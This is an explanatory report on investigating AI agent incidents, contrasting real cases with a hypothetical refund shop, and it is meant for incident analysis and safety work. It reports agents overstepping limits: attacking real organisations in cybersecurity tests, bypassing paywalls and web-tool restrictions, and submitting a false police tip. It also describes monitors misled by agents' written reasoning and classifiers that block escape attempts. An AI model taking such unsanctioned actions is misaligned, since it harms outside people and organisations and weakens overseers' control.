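AISI's *Incident Report* discloses a similar incident from July, in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of AISI's 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no real-world harm. It names five possible contributing factors. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had disabled some safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not told them what they were forbidden to do online.

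Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers behaviour that Anthropic considers much less severe. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to bypass limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

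ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The report mentions no other agent.

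| | Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | AISI's cybersecurity test | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per run | One | One | One, according to the published account |
| Evidence | Transcripts, re-runs, questions to the models, their internal activity | Data transfers, records of 122 runs | Claude's instructions, the text of the tip, police records |
| Technical causes | Open connection; models misread evidence and pressed on | Open connection; some safeguards off | Instructions that did not cover forms |
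| Organisational causes | Misunderstanding with a partner; no earlier test of such a situation | Permissive test without stated limits | Real websites used for invented tasks |
| Time to detection | About seven months for the oldest incident | Up to three days | 72 days |
| Changes | Live blocking, more monitoring, rules for partners, new tests | Internet access no longer standard | No live internet access in internal evaluations for now |

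### How long detection took

AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began. It started investigating within an hour, as Cyber Daily reports, and published its findings a week later. Network traffic is a good signal because it doesn't depend on what an agent writes about its own actions. The refund shop could similarly monitor its hourly refund total.

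Claude sent the police the false tip on 18 July. It went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, and the police had no reason to suspect that an AI agent had sent it. Anthropic could have recognised the tip as Claude's but did not find it until 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, a delay that they called unacceptable.

### Searching for similar cases

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation. To disclose the incidents quickly, the company relied on AI agents to find the relevant material, but they missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

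Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity. Finding known incidents is a sensible check on a search, but a weak one with only four. A search that detects half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴).

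The shop's search is easier because an ordinary program can compare every refund since the pipeline went live with the amount the policy allowed, without interpreting any text. The shop should then look at other pipelines whose checker has the same narrow job.

### When the first explanation is wrong

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet they saw was a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their written reasoning. It also blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

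Anthropic changed its mind partly because of replays in which it edited the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had originally recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The third model, an internal research model, had stopped its original attack after realising that its target was real. It carried on in most re-runs, so its decision to stop the first time may have been luck.

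The models' behaviour needs correcting as well as the misconfigured connection. Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments, but an agent whose job is to work online can't be isolated from the internet. Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in AISI's test, where the connection had been opened deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs.

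Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. OpenAI had a similar difficulty in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

The cause a company names can also depend on its audience. Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including one that blocked checkout, account access and prices for six hours. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents connected a "trend of incidents" with AI-assisted code changes. Amazon said publicly that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer who acted on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-generated code. Both accounts could be accurate,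 but the public one stops at the engineer. A CAST analyst would also ask where the information came from and why no check stopped the change.

### Evidence held by different companies

The refund shop can't assemble the whole record by itself.

| Holder | Part of the record | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Changes to the model and its training, possibly stored inputs and outputs | Whether an update made summaries shorter |
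| Shop, as deployer | Instructions, traces, connecting code, staff decisions | Why nobody compared the amount with the policy |
| Payment company, as tool operator | Payment requests, errors, account records | Which amounts actually went out |
| Customer | Messages and the refund received | Whether the customer's request was unusual |

When agents act for individual people, users may hold a larger share of the information needed to investigate an incident. Ezell and colleagues point out that users may have information about the accounts and permissions they gave an agent, and about their browser settings.

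Some of these records contain personal data or trade secrets, and companies may worry that sharing them creates liability. Public incident databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they usually lack logs. Ezell and colleagues add that a regulator with access to confidential material may lack the expertise to analyse it, and that the public needs some way to hold confidential investigations to account.

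The AISI case required evidence from at least two organisations. AISI had run the test, but Anthropic was better placed to study the model. Anthropic's assessment appeared on 23 October, 80 days after AISI's first report. Two of the actions came from an OpenAI model, so a complete account would also need evidence from OpenAI.

An outside investigator can combine evidence from different sources. For the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the parties can extend it.

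Investigators with access to evidence may not be able to make it public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study that did not concern an incident, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. This disclosure is better than silent redaction, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

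Even a business with complete records of its own agents depends on others for some of the information it needs to investigate an incident. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) is a field report on a small company's multi-agent system, based on about 4,000 recorded conversations from February to July 2026. The system ran on Claude Opus models, so the company would have to ask Anthropic about any change inside the models.

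Before anything goes wrong, the refund shop should settle in its contracts how long each company keeps its records, who may see them after an incident, and how much notice the provider gives of a model change. It should also attach an order number to every request it sends, so that no one has to match the payment company's records with the agents' traces by time and amount.

### Reporting duties in the EU

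Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

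The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the refund pipeline were a high-risk system, the hurried edit to the checker's instructions would be a problem under this rule. The rules for high-risk systems have been postponed until at least December 2027, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then.

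Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for them to show compliance, reports should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues quote both requirements from the third draft, and the final version of July 2025 kept them. The analysis has to cover the model's outputs, the factors that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. First reports are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

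Neither text prescribes a method, so a company could submit a short series of "why" questions and answers or a full CAST analysis. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to conduct the analysis or what information to base it on. The European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 focused on which incidents count as serious and how to report them.

The deadlines start only when the provider becomes aware of an incident. A provider that takes 72 days to notice one can still report it on time, so these rules give providers little incentive to detect incidents early.

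### Choosing and verifying corrections

The table ranks possible corrections for the refund shop, roughly from the weakest to the strongest protection against the same failure.

| Correction | Refund example | How to verify it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an instruction | Tell the policy agent to keep every time limit | Generate many new summaries and count the omissions | A new model starts leaving out limits again |
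| Add a check by an agent | Have the checker compare each amount with the policy | Give it a mixture of right and wrong refunds | It passes some wrong refunds or blocks right ones |
| Add staff review | Have a named employee approve late returns | Plant a wrong refund and time the response | A busy employee approves everything |
| Add a check in code | Block any refund above the permitted maximum | Test returns on days 29, 30 and 31 | The database contains the wrong return date |
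| Remove a permission | Let the agents propose late refunds but not pay them | Try to make such a payment from every agent's account | The agents have another route to the payment tool |

Staff review ranks below a check in code because code applies the same rule to every order. But a person may notice something the rules don't cover, so the shop needs both.

The false tip illustrates the weakness of instructions. Claude's instructions listed prohibited actions but omitted the one it took. Adding forms to the list would address similar false tips but not other unlisted actions. According to a Korean summary of the October report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures. Since real users give ambiguous tasks every day, the company also relies on training and on classifiers that detect dangerous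 actions.

Anthropic's stronger correction was to turn off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. A permission change like this is easy to verify, because a program can try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before each run and cancel the run if it connects. This test would probably have exposed the misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations before any model started work.

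Monitors are harder to verify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers used in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three. Other monitors, which read the models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Tests on known incidents are a minimum requirement, since the next incident may look different. The developer also needs to measure how often a monitor blocks legitimate work.

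Changes to the model itself are the hardest to confirm. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. Their behaviour on real systems could therefore be better than the 30 percent suggests, but it would be irresponsible to test this by letting them attack real companies.

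Corrections that rely on staff also need a live test. If the shop relies on an evening report, it should plant a wrong refund on one of its own accounts on a Saturday and see when somebody suspends the payments. If nobody does so until Monday morning, the correction has failed, even if the report arrived on time and listed the right order.
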